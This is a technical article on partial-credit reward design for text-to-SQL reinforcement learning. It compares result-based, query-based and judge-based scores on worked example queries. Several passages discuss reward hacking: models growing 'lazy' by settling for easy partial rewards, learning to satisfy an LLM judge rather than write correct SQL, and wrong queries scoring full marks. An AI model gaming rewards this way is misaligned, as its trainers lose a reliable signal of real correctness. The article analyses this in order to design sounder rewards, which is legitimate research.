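In the last formula, |T| and |P| are the numbers of rows. Papicchio and colleagues describe both results as sets, which contain no repeats. Q2 would then have four rows and a tuple cardinality of 1, even though they added this score to detect a missing DISTINCT. QATCH's documentation uses lists and counts every row, which gives Q2 the intended 4/5. It also describes cell precision as the share of predicted cells that are in the reference, so a value that appears twice in the prediction counts twice.

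A cell counts as correct if its value occurs anywhere in the other table. Q3 returns 12 cells, and the only values missing from the reference result are Eli and Fay. The cities in their two wrong rows, Oslo and Rome, still earn credit because the reference result lists Ben in Oslo and Dia in Rome. The cell precision of Q3 is therefore 10/12, compared with a row precision of 4/6. Counting each distinct value once would give a cell precision of 7/9.

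QATCH's documentation includes a more extreme example. The reference has the rows a/b and c/d, and a prediction that lists a, b, c and d in a single column gets a cell precision of 1. Accidental matches are more likely with numbers. If the correct answer is 4, the query `SELECT id FROM customers` has a cell recall of 1, because one of the six IDs is 4.

Tuple cardinality partly compensates for this, but it only compares row counts. Q4 gets 1, as would any other query that returned four rows. Q3 and Q5 both get 4/6.

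### Comparing whole columns

*SQL-ASTRA* compares columns by the values they contain. Its algorithm first checks whether the two results are equal as sets of rows and, if so, pays 1. Otherwise it removes repeated rows and reduces each column to its set of distinct values. A reference column matches if some predicted column has exactly the same set. With M matching columns, the score is

0.8 × M² / (reference columns × predicted columns)

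The fraction is the share of reference columns that match, multiplied by the share of predicted columns that match, so missing and surplus columns both lower it. Q4 returns one column, which matches one of the two reference columns, so it gets 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.40. Q2 gets 1 because it passes the initial check, which ignores repeats.

Q3's name column doesn't match, because it contains Eli and Fay as well as the four correct names. Q3 still gets 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20 because Eli and Fay happen to live in cities that were already in the reference result, so its city column matches. If Fay moved to Bergen, Q3 would get 0. Columns with few distinct values, such as a country or a yes/no field, will often match by accident like this.

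Missing rows have equally erratic effects. A query that returns every correct row except Chen's gets 0.20, because another customer lives in Lima and the set of cities stays complete. A query that misses only Dia's row gets 0, because Rome disappears from the set as well. Both queries have a row F1 of 0.86. SQL-ASTRA criticizes the execution match for giving nothing to a result with some data missing, but its own score can also give nothing to a column that lacks one value.

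*PaVeRL-SQL* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler column score. Each reference column scores 1 if its values match those in the predicted result, ignoring row order and formatting, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over the reference columns. Q4 gets 0.50 because the names match but the cities are missing. The scores for Q2, Q3 and Q5 depend on whether repeated values count, which is unclear from the definition. Q2, for example, gets 0 if they count, because of the second Ana, and 1 if they don't.

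Extra columns do not affect this score. A query that selected all four columns of the customers table for the right four customers would score 1, whereas its cell precision would be 0.50 and SQL-ASTRA's formula would give it 0.40. Hao and colleagues argue that, because questions are often vague, a result can be correct in practice if it contains everything the user asked for. They also report a pass/fail version of the score, which allows up to four extra columns by default. This is reasonable for evaluation, but the training reward is ten times the column average and has no such limit, so it gives the model no reason to leave out unrequested columns.

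### Right columns, wrong rows

Column scores have a more serious problem when a query puts correct values in the wrong rows. Suppose a faulty join returns Ana/Rome, Ben/Lima, Chen/Oslo and Dia/Lima, and every customer has the wrong city. No row is correct, but the name column contains exactly the right names and the city column exactly the right cities, including Lima twice.

The table covers Q2 to Q6 and shows this result in its last row. The row scores count repeats. "Column sets" is SQL-ASTRA's score, and "column average" is Hao and colleagues' score. Where the two readings differ, the value for counting repeats comes first. The retrieved-items score, as *GRIPS* defines it, equals row recall in every case.

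| | Row precision | Row recall | Row F1 | Cell precision | Cell recall | Tuple cardinality | Column sets | Column average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 (repeated row) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 or 1.00 |
| Q3 (two extra rows) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0 or 0.50 |
| Q4 (missing column) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
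| Q5 (whole table) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 or 0.50 |
| Q6 (no rows) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recombined rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The recombined result gets 1 on all three scores that Papicchio and colleagues use, so any weighted average of them is also 1. They note that a correct query always gets the full dense score, but this wrong query does too. It also gets the maximum under Hao and colleagues' scoring.

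SQL-ASTRA describes this problem with a similar example of two rows. Its remedy is the factor of 0.8, which keeps a result that matches only by column below a correct one. But the factor doesn't help rank wrong queries. The recombined result, which contains no correct row, gets four times the score of Q3, which contains all of them. A query that lacks a join condition can benefit in the same way. If it pairs each of the four names with each of the three cities, it returns 12 rows, only four of them correct, and its SQL-ASTRA score is again 0.80.

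Row scores avoid this error but give no credit to Q4, whose only fault is a missing column. The two families therefore rank the queries differently, with row F1 much higher for Q3 and SQL-ASTRA's score higher for Q4. Comparing rows after pairing the columns would give credit to both queries and none to the recombined result, but it requires the more complicated matching described above. It still seems the better basis for a training reward, since a model that learns to combine the wrong values will need to unlearn it.

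### Empty results and soft F1

Q6 scores 0 on every measure in the table, although only one number in the query is wrong. It returns no rows, so there is nothing to compare, and `SELECT 1 WHERE False` gets the same zeros. Strictly, the row and cell precision of an empty prediction is 0/0, which an implementation has to define as 0.

An empty reference result causes the opposite problem, because recall is then 0/0. SQL-ASTRA's algorithm gives a reward of 1 if the predicted result is also empty, since the two sets are equal, and 0 if it contains any rows. QATCH sets tuple cardinality to 0 when only one of the tables is empty. So partial credit disappears on the questions where a wrong query can most easily match by coincidence. One remedy is to leave such questions out, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues do in a version of execution accuracy that counts only non-empty results.

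BIRD has its own graded score, called soft F1, which its organizers announced in June 2024 together with Mini-Dev. A guide in a copy of the BIRD code describes it as measuring how similar the result tables are, while allowing for differences in column order and for missing values. Several formulas fit this description, so it isn't enough to determine what Q2 to Q6 would score. For Q3, combining the cell precision and recall from the table into an F1 gives 0.91, while counting a cell only if its whole row is correct gives 0.80.

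The published averages still give a rough idea of how much credit wrong queries receive in practice. On Mini-Dev, BIRD reports an execution accuracy of 47.80 percent and a soft F1 of 52.69 percent for GPT-4. If every correct query has a soft F1 of 1, the remaining 52.2 percent of queries average only about 0.09. For Mixtral 8x7B, a much weaker model, the figures are 21.60 and 22.95 percent, so its wrong queries average about 0.02. These averages include queries that failed to run, but they suggest that most wrong queries receive little or no credit.

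The column average of Hao and colleagues gives failed queries more credit. One of their systems, which uses GPT-5 mini, passed their pass/fail test on 34.1 percent of 135 Spider 2.0 questions and had a column average of 49.9 percent. If every pass has a column average of 1, the failed queries averaged 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.11 on 147 BIRD questions. The models and questions differ too much for a close comparison with soft F1. Training also depends on differences between the wrong queries in a group, which an average doesn't show. But soft F1's average of 0.02 leaves little room for such differences, and it comes from the weaker model, the kind that partial credit is supposed to help most.

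### When the answer is one number

When the correct answer is a single cell, a score meant to be dense is again 0 or 1, because the prediction either contains the value or doesn't. In Kulkarni and Srikumar's dataset, for example, the answer to a question about Michael Phelps and the Pan Pacific Championships is 17, and the answer to one about the years between an archer's first and latest international medals is 9. The definition in *GRIPS* explicitly gives a single value 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

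Suppose the shop's question is "How many customers ordered in 2025?" The correct answer is 4. The last column of the table shows a simple measure of numeric closeness, the smaller number divided by the larger one.

| Query | Result | Cell precision and recall | Tuple cardinality | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025` | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
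| The same without DISTINCT | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same without the date condition | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The same with the year 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT city) FROM customers` | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The four wrong queries get the same cell scores. Each also gets a tuple cardinality score of 1, because each result has one row. If a reward includes tuple cardinality, all four queries get the same partial credit. A group of eight rollouts made up of these four queries would still have equal rewards, so every advantage would be zero.

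Closeness separates the wrong queries but ranks them poorly. The query that counts cities is unrelated to the question, yet it scores higher than the one that only lacks the date condition. The query with the wrong year comes last, although fixing it means changing only one digit. The scores also depend heavily on the data. If Ana had placed 20 orders in 2025 instead of two, the query without DISTINCT would return 23, and its closeness would fall from 0.80 to 0.17 for the same mistake.

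Numeric closeness is a bad basis for partial credit in SQL, at least when the answer is a count or a total. The size of the error indicates very little about which part of the query is wrong, and a number close to the right one isn't useful in itself, as it would be in an estimate of next month's sales.

Two correct queries can return slightly different decimals, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention rounding as one reason why equally valid queries disagree. A tight tolerance for this belongs in the comparator, which decides whether a query is correct. *No Universal Prompt* allows a deviation of 5 percent in numerical answers. For example, if the answer is 10.64, it accepts 10.62 but not 11.64. The same margin would be far too wide for whole numbers. If the answer were the year 2025, it would accept every year from 1924 to 2126.

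Scoring numbers by closeness makes more sense in a table where each number has a label. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026) uses a score called Relative Mapping Similarity to evaluate tables written by neural systems. An entry scores close to 1 only if its row, column and value all match well, and small numeric deviations lower the score less than completely wrong entries do. In a table of sales by city, the predicted figure for Lima would be compared only with the true figure for Lima, which prevents accidental matches between unrelated numbers. But the labels don't show why the figure for Lima is slightly off, so the objection to closeness as a training signal remains.

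For counts, a program could instead rewrite both queries to return the customer IDs they count, then compare those rows. The query without the date condition would return six IDs, four of them correct, for a row precision of 4/6. The query without DISTINCT would return five, with Ana's ID twice, for a precision of 4/5 if the repeat counts as a separate row. The query that counts cities would return no customer IDs and score 0. This order is much more sensible, though the query with the wrong year would still return nothing. The method also loses one advantage of result-based scores, because the program needs a reference query to rewrite and a dataset with answers alone is no longer enough.

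## What can be scored from the query itself?

A program can also grade the text of the predicted query, either alone or against the reference query. This finally gives Q6 some credit, but it may lower Q1's score, because Q1 uses a subquery where the reference uses a join.

### Does it run?

An executability component rewards any query that runs without an error. This is a stricter test than parsing, which only requires the query to follow SQL's grammar. Q7 parses, but it fails because the database has no column called "town". Pourreza and colleagues give 1 only if the query runs, so Q7 gets 0 and the other six get 1. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) builds the same check into its main reward, which is 1.0 for a correct result, 0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for an error. In *Graph-Reward-SQL*, Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025) deduct 1 point for a syntax error and 0.6 for a query that parses but refers to a missing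 column, as Q7 does.

Checking whether a query runs adds almost no computation, because the execution match has to run the query anyway. The check underrates a correct query only if the query exceeds the time limit or uses a function that the database lacks. But most queries soon pass it. Before Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, 93.02 percent of its queries already ran.

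### Shared tables and columns

Many wrong queries read the wrong part of the database. To detect this, Pourreza and colleagues list the tables and columns that each query uses and compute

schema overlap = |items in both queries| / |items in either query|

This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity. The reference query uses seven items, two tables and five columns. Q3 omits the year and Q4 the city, so each gets 6/7. Q7 swaps one real column for an invented one and gets 6/8. Q5 gets 4/8 if the program expands the asterisk into the four columns of the customers table, and 1/7 if it doesn't.

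Q1 uses the same seven items as the reference and gets the full score. So do Q2 and Q6, because Q2's missing DISTINCT and Q6's wrong year don't change which columns the queries read. A parser can extract the names quickly without reading the data. The score underrates correct queries that use different tables or columns from the reference. For example, a query could count each customer's 2025 orders using orders.id and keep the customers whose count is above zero. Its extra column lowers the score to 7/8, below that of Q6.

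### Shared token pairs

Pourreza and colleagues also compare the wording directly. They split both queries into tokens, list every pair of neighboring tokens, and apply the same ratio:

token-pair overlap = |pairs in both queries| / |pairs in either query|

The result depends on how one splits the text. If each word between spaces is a token and the program drops commas and brackets, the reference query has 17 pairs. Q6 changes only the last of them, so it shares 16 pairs out of 18 and gets 0.89. Q1 shares three pairs (`SELECT DISTINCT`, `FROM customers` and `= 2025`) out of 30 and gets 0.10. Removing the prefixes "c." and "o." from the column names would raise this to 0.32, still far below Q6's score.

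The token-pair score therefore places the correct query below every wrong one except Q5. It takes little compute and distinguishes among the near misses, but it measures how closely a query resembles one annotator's way of writing SQL.

*CAPER* (2026) similarly objects that feedback on single tokens spreads the credit over low-level symbols when the actual mistake is in a whole clause, such as a filter or a join. *Progress-SQL* compares queries clause by clause and replaces literal values with placeholders, so that superficial differences count for less. But the only mistake in Q6 is a literal value, the wrong year, so with placeholders its structure matches the reference's exactly. *Progress-SQL* averages this structural score with the token-pair overlap, which still detects the wrong year and gives some credit to queries too broken to parse.

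### Shared operations

Larger units of comparison should be less sensitive to wording. *FINER-SQL* (Hoang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses an "atomic reward" that measures the overlap between the operations in the two queries. A simple version, which may differ from the paper's in detail, would split the reference query into five operations: remove repeats, output the name, output the city, join customers to orders, and keep the year 2025. The score is then the Jaccard similarity between the two queries' lists of operations.

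| | Runs | Schema overlap | Token-pair overlap | Operation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Q2 (no DISTINCT) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Q3 (no date condition) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Q4 (missing column) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Q5 (whole table) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Q6 (wrong year) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Q7 (invented column) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

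Q1 scores much higher than it did with token pairs, but still lower than Q2, Q3 and Q4, because this score treats a subquery and a join as different. A program that recognized the two as the same operation would give Q1 a score of 1. Like the schema score, this one needs only a parser.

Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 67.73 percent on BIRD with a 3-billion-parameter model, which is high for that size. The model card, griffith-bigdata's *FINER-SQL-3B-BIRD*, gives 67.5 percent for training on BIRD data alone. Neither figure measures the effect of the atomic reward alone, because training also included a "memory reward" for reasoning that resembles verified examples, and it started from a model whose name suggests it had already been adapted to writing SQL.

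*EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) looks for the faulty clause by using error messages and running the query one clause at a time, without comparing any wording. For Q7, the error message names the missing column. For Q6, the join alone returns seven rows and adding the date condition leaves none, which suggests that condition is at fault. This test would not penalize Q1, though any comparison with the reference query can.

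### Comparing the structure as a graph

Weng and colleagues deal with differences in wording by rewriting both queries first. A program called Apache Calcite converts each query into a relational operator tree, in which every node is an operation such as a join or a filter, and simplifies it so that many equivalent queries end up with similar trees. A small neural network, trained on pairs of queries, then turns the two trees into vectors h₁ and h₂. The score falls as the distance between them grows:

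graph score = max(0, 1 − ‖h₁ − h₂‖)

The scores for Q1 to Q6 depend on how the network was trained, so they can't be calculated by hand. Q7 gets −0.6 because Calcite can't build its tree. A correct query would also get −0.6 if it used a function Calcite doesn't support.

The network has only 4 million parameters and takes 0.023 seconds per query, compared with 1.088 seconds for the execution reward in the same setup. The time saved depends heavily on the databases, though. Nair and colleagues put execution at 5.5 hours for 400,000 rollouts, or about 0.05 seconds each.

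Weng and colleagues tested several scores on pairs of queries whose equivalence they had checked by hand. For each score, they report the probability that it ranks an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one. On pairs from BIRD, this was 80.4 percent for a comparison of plain syntax trees, 83.6 percent for a rule-based comparison of operator trees, 92.7 percent for execution and 94.1 percent for the network. The network is therefore good at telling right queries from wrong ones, but the test doesn't measure how well it ranks wrong queries against each other, which partial credit requires.

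They then trained models of two sizes on Spider questions, using each score as the reward. The figures are test-suite accuracies.

| Reward | 1.3B model, Spider | 1.3B model, BIRD | 6.7B model, Spider | 6.7B model, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.74 | 13.30 | 69.05 | 21.71 |
| Syntax trees | 59.96 | 12.52 | 70.31 | 22.88 |
| Operator trees, by rules | 62.86 | 14.67 | 70.60 | 26.01 |
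| Execution | 65.28 | 17.21 | 71.66 | 26.66 |
| Operator trees, by network | 67.70 | 16.10 | 72.44 | 26.14 |

The network did better than execution on Spider and slightly worse on BIRD, for both models. It looks like a reasonable substitute for execution where running queries is slow, but not clearly a better reward. Syntax trees, which keep the most superficial differences, gave the worst result among the tree scores in all four columns. Training with them lowered the smaller model's accuracy on BIRD.

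Q1 returns the same rows as the reference on any database, and ideally a tool would prove this. VeriEQL, the tool in Zhu and Choi's reward, checks only databases up to a fixed size. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) describes SQLution, an equivalence verifier that its developers tested on 997 pairs of queries from Spider. Such a tool could in principle certify Q1 and protect correct queries from a structural penalty, though SQLution doesn't support some features, such as window functions. A proof of equivalence couldn't be used to rank Q2 to Q7, because it only separates right queries from wrong ones.

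### Asking a language model

A language model can read both queries and estimate how serious the difference is. The prompt, rather than a formula, defines the score. Pourreza and colleagues give their judge the question, a hint, the reference query and the predicted query, and ask for a number between 0.0 and 2.0. A good judge could distinguish all the wrong queries in the table, and might rate Q6 as much closer to correct than Q5. But the listed inputs include neither the schema nor the results, so for Q7 the judge would have to guess from the reference that "town" doesn't exist.

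The prompt also contains twelve rules, some of which concern style. Under one of them, the judge should prefer an inner join to a nested SELECT, which counts against Q1. Pourreza and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by calling the judge only for queries that fail the execution match, but it returns when the reference is wrong. If the annotator had forgotten DISTINCT, the reference would return Ana twice, and Q1 would fail a comparator that counts repeats. The judge would then compare Q1 with a faulty query under a rule that disfavors nested SELECTs.

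A judge also takes a lot of time. Nair and colleagues estimate that error checks by a language model take about half a second per query. Pourreza and colleagues trained for three epochs on 8,026 questions with six rollouts each, or about 144,000 rollouts in total, and they had to call the judge for each rollout that failed.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, use OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge in two ways. It assigns one of six grades, from "Very Bad" to "Excellent", and it counts the changes that a query needs. A query that needs x changes gets a reward of 1/(x + 1). Q6 needs one change and gets 0.50. Q3 gets 0.50 if the missing condition counts as one change and 0.20 if each of its four tokens counts separately. For Q1, the prompt's instructions conflict. They first define the count as the number of changes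 that would make the query correct, which is zero, and then as the number of elements that differ from the reference query, which is large.

The other two rewards compare the strings and the tokens within each clause. On BIRD, a Qwen model scored 9.5 percent before reinforcement learning, 9.1 with string matching alone, 10.8 with the grades added and 15.5 with all four rewards. The corresponding figures for a LLaMA model were 4.7, 8.2, 8.6 and 8.0, so using all four rewards gave the best score only for the Qwen model. These numbers are also hard to interpret because o3-mini judged whether the test answers were correct without running them. A model that learned to write queries that o3-mini accepts would score higher whether or not its SQL improved.

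### What do the components add?

Pourreza and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on these components. They started with the execution match, added the others one at a time, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BIRD with each combination. In the table below, "Runs" is the percentage of queries that execute, and the two overlap columns show the average similarity to the reference query. For the next column, Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the relevant part of the schema before the model saw it. For the last column, the model received exactly the tables and columns that the reference query uses.

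| Training | Runs | Schema overlap | Token-pair overlap | Accuracy, selected schema | Accuracy, correct schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.02 | 91.57 | 56.09 | 58.73 | 64.01 |
| Fine-tuning on reference queries | 96.80 | 90.20 | 59.54 | 61.53 | 69.23 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 94.71 | 90.71 | 58.02 | 62.84 | 68.12 |
| Execution match only | 95.04 | 92.17 | 57.62 | 62.32 | 68.90 |
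| + executability | 96.41 | 92.17 | 58.34 | 62.84 | 68.97 |
| + schema overlap | 95.76 | 92.95 | 58.34 | 63.10 | 69.23 |
| + token pairs | 96.80 | 92.85 | 62.26 | 63.75 | 69.94 |
| + judge (all rewards) | 96.21 | 92.91 | 61.18 | 64.01 | 70.66 |
| Judge only | 95.56 | 92.26 | 58.10 | 63.75 | 69.16 |
| All rewards, no written reasoning | 94.71 | 92.03 | 58.02 | 62.25 | 68.12 |

Each component raises the quantity it rewards: executability by 1.37 points, schema overlap by 0.78 and token-pair overlap by 3.92. The effects on accuracy are smaller, and the gap is largest for the token-pair component, which raises accuracy by only 0.71 points. Adding the judge to the reward makes the queries less similar to the reference wording but raises accuracy again. Similar wording and correct answers are evidently only loosely related.

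The gains in accuracy are small. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions, and with the correct schema, executability adds one correct answer, schema overlap four, token pairs about eleven and the judge about eleven more, for a total of 27, or 1.76 points. A gap of that size between two models is outside the usual 95 percent margin only if exactly one of them is right on fewer than about 12 percent of the questions. Two separately trained models could easily disagree more often than that. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from the table because it gives only one figure per setting. Another table in the same paper gives 68.12 instead of 69.23 for the model fine-tuned on reference queries, a discrepancy of 1.11 points, which is larger than any of the individual gains.

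The order of the results is better evidence than their size. If the five combinations differed only by chance, their accuracies would come out in rising order one time in 120. This assumes that Pourreza and colleagues fixed the order in advance and left no runs out. The other accuracy column also rises at every step, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same models and questions. Partial credit as a whole probably helped a little in this setup. The experiment can't show how much any one component contributed, and the measured gain for executability and schema overlap is negligible.

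Schema overlap may need a fairer test, because the model was trained with a reduced schema that always included the correct tables and columns. This gave it few chances to choose wrongly. The overlap reward might matter more with a full database of hundreds of columns. *TRUST-SQL* gives a schema reward for a separate exploration step, where the model has to find the relevant tables itself.

The run with only the judge reached 69.16 percent, four more questions correct than the run with only the execution match. This would be surprising if the judge scored only failed queries, because correct queries would have received no reward, so that run presumably used a different rule.

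### Errors that a reward cannot see

Nair and colleagues propose a way to compare such components, which they call reward error sensitivity (RES). For a reward R and a type of error e, it is the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and that of queries without it:

RES(R, e) = | E[R | e present] − E[R | e absent] |

Suppose a model writes Q1 half the time and Q2 the other half, and e is a missing DISTINCT. BIRD's comparator gives both queries a reward of 1, so the sensitivity is 0. A comparator that counts duplicate rows gives Q1 a reward of 1 and Q2 a reward of 0, so the sensitivity is 1.

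Their Reward Blindness theorem states that, when the sensitivity is 0, training contains no systematic signal for removing the error. The proof divides the model's update into a part from queries with the error and a part from queries without it. Zero sensitivity means that both groups have the same average reward, so that average equals the overall average. Training computes advantages by subtracting the overall average from the rewards, so the average advantage is 0 in both groups. The error may still become more or less frequent, but only by chance or because it tends to occur with something the reward detects.

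Suppose the only correct rollout in a group of eight contains an unnecessary join. Training then reinforces the join along with the rest of the query. If the join is equally common in right and wrong queries, this effect cancels out over many groups. But if the model adds the join mostly to queries that are otherwise correct, it will learn to add it more often.

Nair and colleagues give an example of an unnecessary join. To count the enrolled female students, the reference query reads only the students table. The predicted query also joins the enrollment and courses tables but returns the same count, so execution match gives it full credit. They object that the predicted query is slower and more likely to break if the schema changes.

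However, the two counts don't always agree. If the query counts rows, it counts a student enrolled in two courses twice and leaves out a student enrolled in none. The match in this example may therefore be a coincidence, which a hidden database could expose. A join that is redundant on every possible database never makes the answer wrong, so the only objection to it is speed or style. An execution reward can't detect that flaw, and a trainer who cares only about correct answers has little reason to penalize it.

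The evidence for the framework comes from simulations and published statistics, since Nair and colleagues did not train a SQL model. The simulated "model" is a pair of probabilities, one of making a join error and one of making an error in a filter condition, and each "query" contains one, both or neither. When join errors never changed the output, the execution reward left their rate at 20 percent after 2,000 steps, while the filter error rate fell from 30 to 0.4 percent. When 30 percent of join errors did change the output, their rate fell to 5.4 percent by step 500. A reward that also included an imperfect error detector brought it down to 3.3 percent. These results confirm the algebra but can't show how a language model would behave, because its errors can't be reduced to two independent probabilities.

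The statistics describe four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which used reinforcement learning. Nair and colleagues estimate that the execution reward has a sensitivity of 0.52 to errors in filter conditions, 0.31 to join errors and 0.08 to structural errors. Adding the components of Pourreza and colleagues raises the figure for schema errors from 0.35 to 0.48 and the others by at most 0.04, but the formula given for these estimates covers only the execution reward and error detectors. In a rough check that they treat as purely descriptive, Nair and colleagues compared the sensitivities with how much less often each error occurred in the best system than in the worst. The rank correlation was 0.95 for four types of error, but −0.05 when a fifth, incorrect GROUP BY, was included.

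The framework does suggest a component that would be fair to Q1. Nair and colleagues propose scoring the share of a query's filter conditions that match at least one row:

condition score = conditions that match some row / all conditions

Q6 gets 0 because no order dates from 2015, while Q1 gets full marks for its filter on 2025. The check takes about 20 milliseconds and doesn't need a reference query. In the published statistics, between 81 and 96 percent of the queries flagged for an empty condition were wrong. The check would wrongly flag a correct query about 2026 if the shop had no orders that year.

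## How should the components be combined and weighted?

GRPO uses a single reward for each rollout, so a trainer with several component scores has to combine them into one number. Published systems take a weighted sum of the components, sort queries into a few fixed reward tiers, or give an overlap score only to queries that pass a required check.

### Sums, tiers and gates

Pourreza and colleagues use a weighted sum:

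R = 3 × execution match + 2 × judge + executability + schema overlap + token-pair overlap + format

The format component is 1 if the rollout puts its reasoning and its query inside the prescribed tags, and 0 otherwise. Correct queries skip the judge and, according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, get a judge score of 1.

Fixed tiers are much simpler. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tiers as Luo and colleagues: 1 for a correct result, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a query that fails to run. Yao and colleagues argue that more elaborate rewards encourage reward hacking. They also report, without giving figures, that finer rewards made their models "lazy", meaning that the models settled for easy partial rewards.

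The gated reward of Papicchio and colleagues starts from an overlap score between the two result tables:

- R = 0 if the query fails to run
- R = 0.1 if it runs but has little overlap with the reference result
- R = the overlap score otherwise

The table below uses the overlap score from an earlier version of their paper, which is the plain average of cell precision, cell recall and tuple cardinality. The table assumes that every rollout has the right format. It also assumes that repeated rows count, which makes Q2 wrong. Each range for the weighted sum runs from its value at the lowest judge rating (0) to its value at the highest (1).

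| | Weighted sum | Fixed tiers | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | 8.10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Q2 (repeated row) | 3.83–5.83 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Q3 (two extra rows) | 3.62–5.62 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Q4 (missing column) | 3.69–5.69 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Q5 (whole table) | 2.55–4.55 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Q6 (wrong year) | 3.89–5.89 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Q7 (invented column) | 2.54–4.54 | 0 | 0 |

The three rewards differ most on Q6. With equal judge ratings, the weighted sum ranks it first among the wrong queries because its text is nearly identical to the reference. The gated score ranks it last among the queries that run because it returns no rows. Fixed tiers put it in the same tier as Q2 to Q5.

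The weighted sum has no gate, so Q7 can earn half of the maximum 9 points without returning a result. Before the judge's rating is added, Q7 scores almost the same as Q5, and a judge that recognized Q7 as a near miss would put it well ahead of Q5. That may be the right order, since Q7 needs only one name changed. But a trainer who wants every query that crashes to score below every query that runs can't rely on this sum.

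Q1 also loses 0.90 points because its wording differs from the reference query's; a word-for-word copy would get 9. If the comparator ignored repeated rows, Q2 would count as correct and get 8.83, more than Q1. Fixed tiers and the gated score give every correct query the same reward.

### Keeping wrong queries below correct ones

The dominance condition requires that

lowest reward of any correct query > highest reward of any wrong query

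For a weighted sum, this limits how much weight the partial components can carry. Let w_E be the weight of the execution match and w₁, …, w_K the weights of the other components, each of which scores between 0 and 1. Let mₖ be the lowest score that a correct query can get on component k. In the worst case, a wrong query gets 1 on every partial component, so the condition becomes

w_E + Σₖ wₖmₖ > Σₖ wₖ

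or, rearranged,

Σₖ wₖ(1 − mₖ) < w_E

If a correct query can score 0 on every partial component, all the mₖ are 0, and the total weight of the partial components must be less than the weight of the execution match. If all the weights add up to 1, the partial components must total less than half.

A correct query always runs, so executability has m = 1 and drops out of the inequality. So does an overlap score that gives every correct result full marks. These components can carry almost all the weight, as long as the execution match has some. The inequality does limit the weights of schema overlap and token-pair overlap, because a correct query can score low on them due to its wording.

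Pourreza and colleagues say they chose their weights so that no incorrect query can get a higher reward than a correct one. Whether this is true depends on the judge. They give its scale as 0.0 to 2.0 in the prompt but 0 to 1 in the pseudocode. In the main text, they write only that the judge evaluates failed queries, which could mean that correct ones get nothing from this component. The next table compares the four possible readings for rollouts in the right format. In the table, Q6 has the judge's highest rating, as it might if the judge overlooked the wrong year.

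| Judge's scale | Judge score of a correct query | Q1 | Q6 | Least for a correct query | Most for a wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 8.10 | 5.89 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 6.10 | 5.89 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 8.10 | 7.89 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 6.10 | 7.89 | 5 | 8 |

The claim is guaranteed to hold only under the first reading. Under the second and third, Q1 scores 0.21 points higher than Q6, but a correct query that used different tables could score lower than Q6. Under the fourth, Q6 scores higher than Q1 if its rating is above about 1.1 out of 2.

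The first reading is the most plausible. The prompt's range of 0 to 2 may already include the judge's weight of 2, which would make the two scales agree. The pseudocode's rule would also explain why the run with only the judge did so well, because correct queries would still have received the full reward. So the claim probably holds for Pourreza and colleagues' own training, but anyone who copies the weights and the prompt without the rule for correct queries could easily lose the guarantee.

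Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, use another weighted sum, for a model that can run exploratory queries before giving its final answer:

R = 2 × format + exact text match + 3 × execution + entity match + 2 × exploration

The execution component gives one point if the query runs and another if its result is correct. With a weight of 3, it contributes 6 points for a correct query and 3 for a wrong query that runs. Entity match is the share of the reference query's tables and columns that the prediction also uses. The exploration component is 0 if the model repeats an exploratory query. Otherwise, it is 1 if the final result is correct. If the final result is wrong, it is below 1 and rises with the number of exploration steps.

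A correct rollout gets at least 10 points if it has the right format and repeats no exploratory query, while a wrong rollout gets less than 8. But a correct rollout that has the wrong format and repeats an exploratory query can score lower than a wrong one. Q1 would then get only 7 points, 6 for execution and 1 for its tables and columns, while Q2 could get almost 8 with the right format and a long exploration. Making the format a gate would prevent this, because format points could no longer make up for a wrong result.

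The condition becomes harder to meet when the reward for a correct result shrinks. *Progress-SQL* lets the model revise its query over several turns and multiplies this reward by a factor below 1 for each extra turn. If the factor were 0.5, a query that first became correct on the fourth turn would keep an eighth of the reward. The condition then has to hold for the last turn the trainer allows, when the reward is smallest.

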